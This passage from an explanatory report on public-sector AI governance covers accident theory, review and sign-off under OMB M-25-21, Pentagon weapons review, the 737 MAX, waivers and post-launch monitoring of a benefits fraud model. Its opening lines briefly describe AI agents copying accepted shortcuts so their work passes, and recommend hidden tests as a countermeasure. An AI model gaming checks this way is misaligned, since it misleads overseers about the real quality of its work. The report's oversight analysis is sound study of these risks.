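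The owner should therefore test a whole team of agents, with an accepted shortcut already in the log. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The agency's software could require a figure from the payslip before closing a claim. It might also delete rejected shortcuts from the log, but Vaid leaves testing that to future research.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

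The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that good management could not prevent every accident of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that small failures will eventually combine into an accident in any system that is both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each step quickly sets off the next, which leaves little time to notice a problem and intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

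Tight coupling can also cause human oversight to fail. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it and did not intervene.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes crews that train constantly, watch each other's work and let even the most junior sailor on deck halt flight operations. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm (1995) describe a seaman who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes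 to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. In one of his cases, from 1968, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its missile warning station in Greenland, partly to check whether the station had survived if contact was lost. The bomber caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, it could have destroyed the station and looked like the start of a Soviet attack, so a flight intended as a safety measure had created a new way for the warning system to fail.

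Both theories are hard to test. Perrow predicted that accidents would happen eventually but not how often, so even 30 safe years would not prove him wrong. The Berkeley group chose to study organisations that had already succeeded. An aircraft carrier's crew can also practise the same landings thousands of times, whereas a benefits agency changes its software every few months and is usually short of staff. Relying on the agency to become as careful as the crew would be unwise, but it could still thank people who report mistakes.

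However, an agency can make its systems less tightly coupled. Physics determines how fast events unfold in a reactor, but the benefits agency's own payment rule determines how soon a flag stops a payment. Suppose the agency waited ten working days after a flag before stopping payment. In that time the model would flag about 2,060 claims, and caseworkers could review 2,000. At first, hardly any honest claimants would lose a payment, whichever group the model treated unfairly and whatever the reason. The backlog would still grow slowly, and the agency would pay some incorrect claims for an extra ten days. Those drawbacks seem acceptable in return for protection against failures that nobody has predicted.

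### Who owns the effects between systems

Even when every system has an owner, there can be no one responsible for how the systems affect one another. The programme official may be responsible for the fraud model, someone else for the loan office's software, and a third person for the identity checker. None of them has the task of finding the loop or the shared backlog.

The simplest rule would make whoever adds the newest system responsible for predicting how it and the existing systems will affect one another. That person has a budget, a deadline and a reason to ask questions, and can still delay the launch. The official who bought the fraud model would have to trace its flags into the payment system and would probably find the payment rule. But the rule wouldn't cover later changes to existing systems, such as the loan office starting to share its records two years after launch. A better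 rule would give this responsibility to anyone who adds or changes a system.

Even then, the requirement could be unfair to small teams. A team that wants to add a harmless translation tool might have to investigate dozens of old, undocumented systems, and would be tempted to skip the investigation or give up the tool. The team should have to trace only what its tool affects and what affects the tool, and the owners of the older systems should have to answer the team's questions.

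*Whoever runs the shared platform* can see things that individual owners can't. The payments office would notice if the number of stopped payments doubled in a week, and could suspend further stops, as the futures exchange paused trading. A team that provides one language model to 40 programmes could update them a few at a time, so that a bad version doesn't reach them all on the same day. However, platform staff see volumes more easily than consequences. To the payments office, a stopped payment to a seasonal worker looks like any other. Systems that affect one another through claimants or caseworkers may not share a platform.

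An *integration office* would test systems together. It could send invented claimants through the whole process, from the phone call to the payment, and would be a natural place to test teams of AI agents. It could also bring developers together. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to coordinate on such tests but may worry about commercially sensitive information.

The main problem is time. If an agency has 200 AI systems and each interacts with four others, there are 400 pairs to test. A staff of six could spend about three days a year on each pair, which would leave no time to test groups of three or repeat tests after an update.

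A *central register* would record which systems use which models and data, ideally across the whole government. If one agency found that a model misreads seasonal earnings, the register would show which other agencies should check their systems. No single agency could easily work that out, so a register is the best way to deal with shared errors. But agencies may fail to report their systems, as happened in California, and a register can't be used to test systems or stop their launch.

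| Owner of the effects between systems | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever adds or changes a system | The payment rule, when the fraud model arrives | Slow effects that appear long after the change |
| Whoever runs the shared platform | A surge in stopped payments, or a bad update to a shared model | Late rent, and systems that meet somewhere else |
| Integration office | The backlog, the loan loop and agents that copy each other | Links missing from its map, and pairs it has no time to test |
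| Central register | Several agencies relying on one faulty model | Unregistered systems, and failures that nobody has reported |

None of them would have caught the false tip in Philadelphia, because the agency had not added or registered anything. The owner of a public form has to plan for visitors like the one that sent the tip.

For the benefits agency, whoever adds or changes a system should by default be responsible for its effects on other systems, since that person knows what is about to change and can stop it. The payments office should have a limit above which it keeps paying people, and the government should keep a register. An integration office is worth its cost mainly where there are many systems and a combined failure could be severe, as in defence or air traffic control.

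Owners will sometimes disagree. The official in charge of the fraud model may want the loan office to stop sharing its records, while the loan office says the model should ignore them. If they can't settle this within a few weeks, the most junior manager with authority over both should decide, and the two systems should stay disconnected until then.

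## Independent review, sign-off and exemptions

After the owner of the fraud model has searched for failures, an *independent reviewer*, someone who took no part in building the model, checks the owner's work. A named official then decides whether the agency will use the model. Approving it is a *risk acceptance*, in which the official signs a record that the agency will use the model despite the remaining risks. Officials in Michigan and the Netherlands received warnings and carried on anyway, so it matters whether the official who signs has to read the reviewer's comments and whether they can ignore them.

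### From assessment to signature

For US federal agencies, M-25-21 sets out what has to happen before the launch of any high-impact AI, which would normally include a fraud model. After testing the system, the agency goes through four steps:

1. Somebody, ideally the owner, writes an impact assessment. It must compare the AI with the way the agency works now, and consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it. It must also set dates for reassessment and say what happens after a significant change to the system.
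2. The reviewer, who must work for the agency and have taken no part in development, reads the assessment and points out concerns or gaps.
3. The agency adds the reviewer's comments to the assessment and gives them to the person accepting the risk when that person makes the decision.
4. That person signs.

The third step is the most valuable because an official who signed under OMB's rule could hardly deny knowing about a reviewer's warning. The Dutch finance ministry, by contrast, had to hire accountants to find out who had seen the Palmen memo.

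But the official can sign off without answering the reviewer's warning, for example, that the assessment doesn't explain what happens to a claim after the model flags it. The official may also have written the assessment, since OMB lets the same person both identify the risks and accept them.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these steps and OMB's other safeguards, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. That gives them a strong reason to produce the paperwork, though it can have very little substance.

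### A useful record and an empty one

Both of these records for the fraud model would contain an assessment, a review and a signature.

| Part of the record | Useful | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency will use | Version 4.2 of the model. Each flag stops payment until a caseworker reads the claim | An AI tool to support fraud detection |
| Known harm | The model flags 12% of seasonal workers' correct claims and 2.5% of other people's, so about 5,880 seasonal workers' payments a year will be late | Some groups may be affected more than others |
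| What nobody tested | Claims made in a recession. The supplier refused access to its training data | Testing is complete |
| Reviewer's comment | Why does payment stop before anyone has read the claim? | No concerns |
| Official's reply | There is no good reason, and the payments office will change the rule by March | None |
| Options | Launch as planned, launch but keep paying flagged claimants, or wait | Approve or reject |
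| Conditions | Suspend the model if it flags more than 1,100 claims in a week | The agency will monitor performance |
| Signature | The programme official, for 12 months | On behalf of the AI working group |

Every statement in the empty record could be true, but someone who had never seen the fraud model could have written it. An agency can quickly check its own records by asking whether each sentence would fit a different system just as well.

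The options an official is given can change the decision. Suppose reviews take two weeks, and an average wrong claim costs the agency $1,000 spread evenly over a year. If the agency kept paying flagged claimants until a caseworker had read their claims, it would lose about $38 more on each of the 16,000 wrong claims it catches, or $615,000 a year. The model would still save more than $15 million, and seasonal workers would avoid losses of about $1 million. An official with those figures would surely launch the model without stopping payments during review, but might never learn that this was possible if the only choices were to approve or reject the model.

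### How independent the reviewer is

OMB's only test of independence is that the reviewer wasn't involved in development. When an agency buys a model, the supplier has developed it, so the test excludes almost nobody at the agency. Read literally, the rule would let the programme official's deputy review the fraud model, even if the deputy had chosen it. A deputy whose next promotion depends on the official is unlikely to write anything that delays the launch. The reviewer should report to someone who doesn't run the programme and isn't judged by how much AI the agency adopts, which may rule out the chief AI officer.

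The reviewer also needs to know enough to notice what the assessment leaves out. OMB asks for a review of the assessment, not of the system, so a statistician could check every error rate and still not learn about the payment rule if the assessment omits it. Before reading the assessment, the reviewer should follow one flagged claim from the model to the claimant's bank account. This would take a morning, and someone who knows benefits could do it better than someone who knows machine learning.

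Reviewers are likely to have little time for each system. If an agency has 30 high-impact systems and one reviewer who works 220 days a year, each system gets about seven days. If each system also needs a new review after each of two updates a year, the reviewer has less than two and a half days per review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called having people check AI "untenable". The official was speaking of supervision in general rather than reviews before launch, but both need experienced staff, and a department that can't spare them for supervision will struggle to spare them for reviews.

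Publishing reviewers' comments would give reviewers a reason to write good ones, since they would know that outsiders will read them. OMB requires agencies to publish summaries of some decisions, such as exemptions, but not impact assessments or reviewers' comments. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have fallen short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

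The reviewer can't stop a launch. A veto would fix this but would make the reviewer too cautious, just as a test office with a veto might always want another test. It seems better to require the official to answer each comment in writing, and to send the decision one level up if the official rejects a serious one. Most disagreements would then end quickly, because few officials want to explain to their boss why they rejected a warning.

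### Weapons that choose their own targets

M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. The Pentagon has a more demanding process, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the weapon needs senior approval twice, on top of the usual testing. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. If the weapon's operating state changes later, for example because of machine learning,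 it must go through testing again.

The early approval is worth copying because design changes cost little before the system is built. If the benefits agency had held a review before it signed the contract, it could have asked the supplier to reduce false flags while it was still free to buy from someone else. Requiring several approvals is riskier because each signer may assume that the others have looked closely, which recreates the problem of many hands among more senior staff. An agency that wants three signatures should have each person sign for something different. The head of payments, for instance, could certify what happens to a claimant's money after a flag.

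The Pentagon's review is hard to evaluate because few weapons, if any, seem to have gone through it. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Breaking Defense points out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or those that did had received waivers. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, so legislators, at least, should now be able to tell which explanation is right.

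Much also depends on what counts as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they could operate on their own. The defence company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The military could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon by changing only its instructions to operators. The fraud model could change in the same way if busy caseworkers began confirming its flags without reading the claims. Reviews should therefore cover changes in how people use a system as well as changes to its software.

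The directive may soon change. In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the current review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports.

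### A test office and its staff

The Pentagon also has a permanent body of reviewers, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which has overseen trials of new weapons in realistic conditions for more than 40 years. POGO, a group that monitors government waste and abuse, says these trials are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. The fraud model needs the same kind of trial, because it can do harm while meeting its specification.

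The office doesn't run the weapons programmes, and it reports every year to Congress as well as to the Pentagon's leaders. That makes it much more independent than a reviewer under M-25-21, but it still depends on the defence secretary for staff.

In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). He expected to save $300 million a year. By that September the office had grown back to 45 positions.

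The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing and others had been cancelled or merged, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programmes per civilian position to almost four. It also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track process for fielding weapons, and staff worried that the armed services could use this process to avoid some tests.

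GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. DOT&E's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive, saying that the office continues to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations.

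Staff who have just lost most of their colleagues have reasons to object to the cuts, and GAO didn't report any weapon failing because of them. However, an office with fewer testers will find fewer failures, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Congress set the office's duties by law but left its size largely to the defence secretary, whose weapons it tests. GAO asked whether the office needs more say over its own staffing. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

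### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

If a government has too few reviewers, it can let the manufacturer do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act on the FAA's behalf, although Boeing still paid them. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

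The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which followed fixed rules to push the nose back down. Originally, MCAS worked only in rare manoeuvres at high speed, when two different kinds of measurement triggered it, and it could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move that part of the tail by 2.5 degrees, do so repeatedly, and act on a single sensor's reading.

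On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The same failure caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people.

Investigators found that Boeing had kept important information from the FAA. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this result. It also got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess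 Boeing's plans for it.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA was also at fault after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a failure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. This time the regulator had predicted the failure, but relied on new instructions to pilots to limit the risk until the software was fixed.

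MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower the pilots. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also stops the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It has reorganised the unit that represents the regulator, but an expert panel found in 2024 that the unit's members could still face retaliation, for example through their pay.

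The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying also became extremely safe during the decades when manufacturers did much of the checking. The new law's compromise seems right for AI too. The benefits agency can let its supplier measure the fraud model's accuracy, but should itself check any assumption about what caseworkers, payment systems and claimants will do.

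The 2016 change to MCAS also shows that updates can be risky. M-25-21 requires a new assessment after a *significant modification*, meaning one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency can't easily tell whether a change has done that without evaluating the system again. It would do better to rerun a short, fixed set of tests after every update and order a full review if any result changes by more than an agreed amount.

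### Pilots, waivers and reclassification

An official who wants to avoid M-25-21's safeguards can call the launch a pilot, decide that the system isn't high-impact, or obtain a *waiver* (a recorded exemption from one or more safeguards). All three also have legitimate uses.

A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks the certification centrally. People must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable". OMB doesn't define a limited scale or set a maximum duration. A three-month pilot on 5% of claims would cover 12,500 claims and flag about 570, including roughly 70 correct ones from seasonal workers. That is a reasonable way to learn, provided somebody reviews those 70 claims. If the agency kept extending the pilot or adding regions, it could eventually run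 the whole fraud check without an assessment. The certification should include an end date and a maximum number of claims.

The conditions for a waiver are stricter. The chief AI officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment of the particular system and its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it where the law allows.

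The second ground is easier to abuse than the first, because paying benefits, for example, is a critical operation and nearly any test interferes with it for a while. Recertification is a useful check, but it is done by the same person who granted the waiver, who is also responsible for promoting AI. OMB doesn't limit how many times that person can renew the waiver.

| Way round review | Who decides | Main condition | Who finds out |
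|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot under M-25-21 | Chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration | The agency |
| Waiver under M-25-21 | Chief AI officer | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | OMB, and the public in summary |
| Finding that a listed use isn't high-impact | An official, often in the programme | AI's output isn't a principal basis for an important decision | Chief AI officer, and the public in summary |
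| Waiver of Directive 3000.09's senior review | Deputy secretary of defence | Urgent military need | Congress |

Reclassification is the most tempting of these for a programme official, because it needs nobody else's approval and removes all the safeguards at once.

The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's revised AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The directive took effect in September 2026. One of the bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour.

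Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a ban indefinitely without telling Congress or the public, and that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office would have to review the decision. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought that any competent officer could write a justification to avoid this requirement.

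The condition probably protects some safeguards. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so its rules on waivers should still apply if the officer wanted to skip the impact assessment for a high-impact system. But the surveillance ban is the department's own rule, and M-25-21 has no equivalent, so waiving the ban would not conflict with it. The critics' case is therefore strongest for the uses that the department considered bad enough to prohibit. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's AI was subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that ICE would check a contractor's use of AI against the directive. This doesn't answer the objection, because the directive contains the waiver.

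There is a good case for some flexibility in urgent operations. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat. If hostile drones are already flying over a base, soldiers may be safer with a partly tested defence than with none.

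The same can be true of civilian emergencies. Suppose a river floods, and an agency has an untested model that finds stranded people in aerial photographs. Testing would take three weeks, and by then the rescue would be over. The agency should use the model straight away to send extra boats, but it shouldn't call off a search because the model found nobody. A waiver could set these terms, expire after 30 days, and go to the privacy and civil rights offices on the day the officer signs it. Testers could start work on the model while the waiver is in force.

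Many emergencies are also predictable enough to prepare for. The Atlantic hurricane season starts on June 1 every year, so an agency that wants to use AI to assess storm damage can test it in April.

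## Monitoring, audit and consequences after launch

The fraud model's owner still has to look for failures after launch, because nobody could have found some of them earlier. For example, two years later the delivery company starts paying its riders every evening. The owner needs to notice a failure caused by a change like this while it affects few people, and someone must be able to stop it.

### Starting with a few claims

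In a *staged release*, an agency first uses a new system on a small share of real cases and expands it only if the results are acceptable. If the benefits agency used the fraud model on 5% of claims for eight weeks, the model would flag about 350 claims, including about 45 correct ones from seasonal workers. If the agency used it on all claims, the model would flag about 900 correct claims from seasonal workers in the same period. Unlike a silent trial, a staged release affects real payments, so the owner can find out about the effects of delayed payments, such as late rent.

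The agency should choose the 5% at random, for example by the last digits of the case number. Starting with one office would be easier, but a city office may have no fruit pickers among its claimants. People who pick fruit from May to September mostly claim in winter, so a release that began in June could look fine until October.

### Measures that reveal the unexpected

M-25-21 requires agencies to keep testing high-impact AI after launch and to have people review it periodically, "where feasible". They must design their monitoring to detect "unforeseen circumstances", as well as changes to the system, its data or its context. They must also respond to the problems they find.

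An owner can detect failures nobody has foreseen by measuring what happens to people. An owner who tracks only the model's error rate will notice only that the model has got worse. If the owner also tracks how long honest claimants wait for their money, they will see a longer wait whether the model, the payment software or a staff shortage caused it. To spot harm that begins on the first day, the owner also needs to know how long people waited before launch.

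The total number of flags can hide a failure that affects a small group. Suppose 4,000 delivery riders at one company claim benefits each year and the model flags half of their claims. That adds about 35 flags a week to the usual 873, which is hard to notice because chance alone often moves the weekly total by 30. But if the owner lists flags by employer, the list will show that the model flags half of that company's riders and only 4.5% of claimants in general.

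The agency's computers could produce a weekly list of the employers, occupations and postcodes whose flag rates have risen most. A caseworker could read it in ten minutes. Complaints can also reveal new problems if staff write down what each complaint is about instead of ticking a box marked "payment query".

### Alarms for the fraud model

The owner should set alarm thresholds before launch, when nobody yet has to defend the model's record. For example, if the supplier has retrained the model so that it flags 3% of correct claims from every group, including seasonal workers, the alarms might look like this.

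| Measure | Normal value | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in a week | 873 | 960 | Check the data feed and the model's version |
| Flags in a week | 873 | 1,100 | Suspend the model and keep paying flagged claimants |
| Share of reviewed flags that prove right, each month | 35% | Below 32% | Ask the supplier what has changed |
| Seasonal workers' correct claims flagged, each month | 3% | Above 4% | Keep paying flagged seasonal workers |
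| Flag rate for any employer with at least 50 claims in a month | 4.5% | 15% | A caseworker reads the claims |
| Claims waiting for review | Below 1,400 in the first year | 2,000 | Pay everyone who has waited ten working days |
| Wrong claims found among 1,500 unflagged ones, each quarter | 6 | 13 | Test the model on recent claims |

If claims arrived independently, chance alone would produce 960 flags in about one week in 700. But a factory closure can bring in thousands of claims at once, so the first alarm leads only to a check. If 400 employers had around 50 claims each, the employer alarm would go off by mistake about once a month, which is acceptable because the response takes little effort.

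The last alarm is the weakest. If the model began to miss twice as many wrong claims, the quarterly sample would contain about 13 missed claims on average, so the alarm would fail to go off about half the time. It is still worth having because the other measures reveal little about the wrong claims the model misses.

The backlog alarm will go off even if the model works perfectly. The queue grows by 1,400 claims a year, so it will reach the alarm threshold of 2,000 after about 17 months. If the same caseworkers also read the 6,000 unflagged claims in the yearly sample, that will happen in about three months. The agency needs about 17 more caseworkers to do both jobs and keep the queue from growing. At $80,000 each, they would cost $1.4 million a year, less than a tenth of the $16 million the model saves. The agency should subtract that cost from the savings it announces.

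### When to assess the model again

M-25-21 requires a new assessment after a significant modification, which can include a change in the conditions or context in which an agency uses the AI. For example, if the payments office began to withhold money for longer, the agency might have to reassess the fraud model even though the software had not changed.

The people who make such changes may never have heard of the model. The agency could put a note beside the rule in the payment manual, telling anyone who changes the rule to inform the model's owner. It should also reassess the model before the official's 12-month approval expires, and whenever an alarm goes unexplained for two weeks.

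### Stopping the model and reporting what happened

The programme official can suspend the model without asking permission, and needs a named deputy who can do so at night and on holidays. M-25-21 calls for a fail-safe where practicable but doesn't require agencies to name the person who can use it.

The deputy should know in advance how much it would cost to suspend the model by mistake. The model saves about $44,000 a day, so suspending it unnecessarily for two days would cost at most $88,000, and the agency could recover some of that by scoring the missed claims later. Without that figure, a deputy alone on a Friday evening might put off the decision until Monday.

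The agency should also practise working without the model, perhaps by switching it off for a day every six months. A drill might reveal that the payment software treats a missing score as a flag and stops everyone's payments.

After a failure, the owner should write an incident report specific enough for another agency to use. For example, it could state that in three weeks the model flagged 115 of 231 claims from riders whose employer pays them daily, that a caseworker spotted this on the weekly list, and that the agency paid the riders and asked the supplier for a correction. Any other agency with the same model could then check its own claims in an afternoon, which it couldn't do if the report said only "An issue affecting some users has been resolved." The owner should also report near misses. M-25-21's monitoring rule doesn't require agencies to share this information with each other,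 so the owner has to decide to do it.

### Whether the people exist

An alarm helps only if someone has time to respond to it. In October 2026 GAO published a review of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sets policy, and the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the work.

The Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to help these organisations solve shared problems, but it didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the review, officials from four parts of the department said collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that time. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others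 did while it set up its own governance. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter defining its members' roles or how often it should meet. GAO warned that the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

The central office also lacks staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an ethicist, and by February 2026 the office had filled three. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. If those three people had to monitor all 378 known Pentagon AI use cases, they would have less than two days a year for each. In practice they rely on the services and agencies, so GAO asked ten of these organisations about one AI use case each.

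EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results of this survey, which ran from June to August 2025:

- Seven respondents said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.
- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they hadn't.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.
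- Nine organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

GAO cautioned that we can't infer from ten cases how common these problems are across the department. Not knowing about monitoring is also less worrying if a system is years from use. But the owner of the fraud model couldn't set any alarms without first deciding what to monitor, and the necessary records are easier to build into a system than to add later. Some respondents also had practical obstacles. One from the Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and one from the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models weren't transparent enough.

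GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email, but neither has a completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing.

Agreement may not lead to action. GAO had earlier asked the Pentagon for a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and in August 2024 promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but a year later it had sent GAO no further information. In 2025 it also eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions, around a tenth of the total. GAO found that the department had not evaluated the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

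Unclear roles had made matters worse. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the AI office's work on strategy and policy in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024). The Pentagon had created the office by merging four others, and more than 60 official documents still assigned responsibilities to those four. The draft policies meant to correct this covered only six of the documents. The new office and the chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was in charge of it.

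The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the inspector general's recommendations, but it supplied a missing implementation plan and said it was preparing the overdue policy. By 2026 GAO could cite a finished directive on the office's duties. But in August 2025 the department had made the office report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. The memo ordering the change said it would help drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

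Civilian agencies have similar trouble. GAO lists hiring and developing AI staff among the difficulties at Veterans Affairs. Britain's defence ministry called a shortage of skilled people its greatest challenge. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. According to Will, he said cuts had left the department without the staff or contract support to do it. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools they use. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

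Rojas's conditions are sensible for security, but they would miss many unintended failures. If an AI agent reviewed the fraud model's flags, a network monitor could record every file the agent opened, but it wouldn't show that a fruit picker had missed her rent. Automatic alarms can reduce the number of people an agency needs, as long as somebody remains to investigate the alarms. An agency that can't spare anyone to do so has a good reason not to launch the system.

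### Who checks the owner

The owner might set alarms and then ignore them, so somebody else has to check. An auditor could begin by asking what the owner did about each of the last three alarms. If there have been no alarms in two years, the thresholds are probably too loose, or nobody is watching. GAO includes continuous monitoring in its framework for holding agencies accountable for AI, so owners at US agencies should expect such questions.

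Each inspector general works inside a single agency, which makes it easier to learn how the agency operates, and reports to both its head and Congress. The president can remove inspectors general, which limits their independence, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and can compare agencies, but it can study only a few systems closely. Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold funding, though it usually needs an auditor or a journalist to tell it where to look. Courts can consider only the cases that people bring.

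Public inventories help with oversight by showing which AI systems exist. For a review of generative AI, GAO used the inventories of 11 agencies. It couldn't do the same for the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory requirement. Officials reported 378 Pentagon use cases and told GAO that the true number was probably higher.

### Records that auditors couldn't get

Even an auditor with a legal right to records may not receive them. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined DOGE teams' access to computer systems at six agencies and whether the agencies had kept the data safe. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* that four agencies gave incomplete information. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs didn't respond to questions about DOGE's access.

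GAO established that the teams could access more than 23 systems at the other four agencies, but not how much they could do in them. Three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records. One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also cited "an undue burden on its operations". The general counsel of NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO replied that its authority was clear and that agencies had routinely given it such information.

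This audit was about data security in a politically sensitive programme, so an ordinary review of a fraud model might go more smoothly. Veterans Affairs had cooperated with GAO's review of AI purchases. But an agency has most reason to refuse access when a system has become embarrassing, which is when auditors most need it. GAO can sue for records but rarely does. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit against Vice President Dick Cheney over the records of an energy task force.

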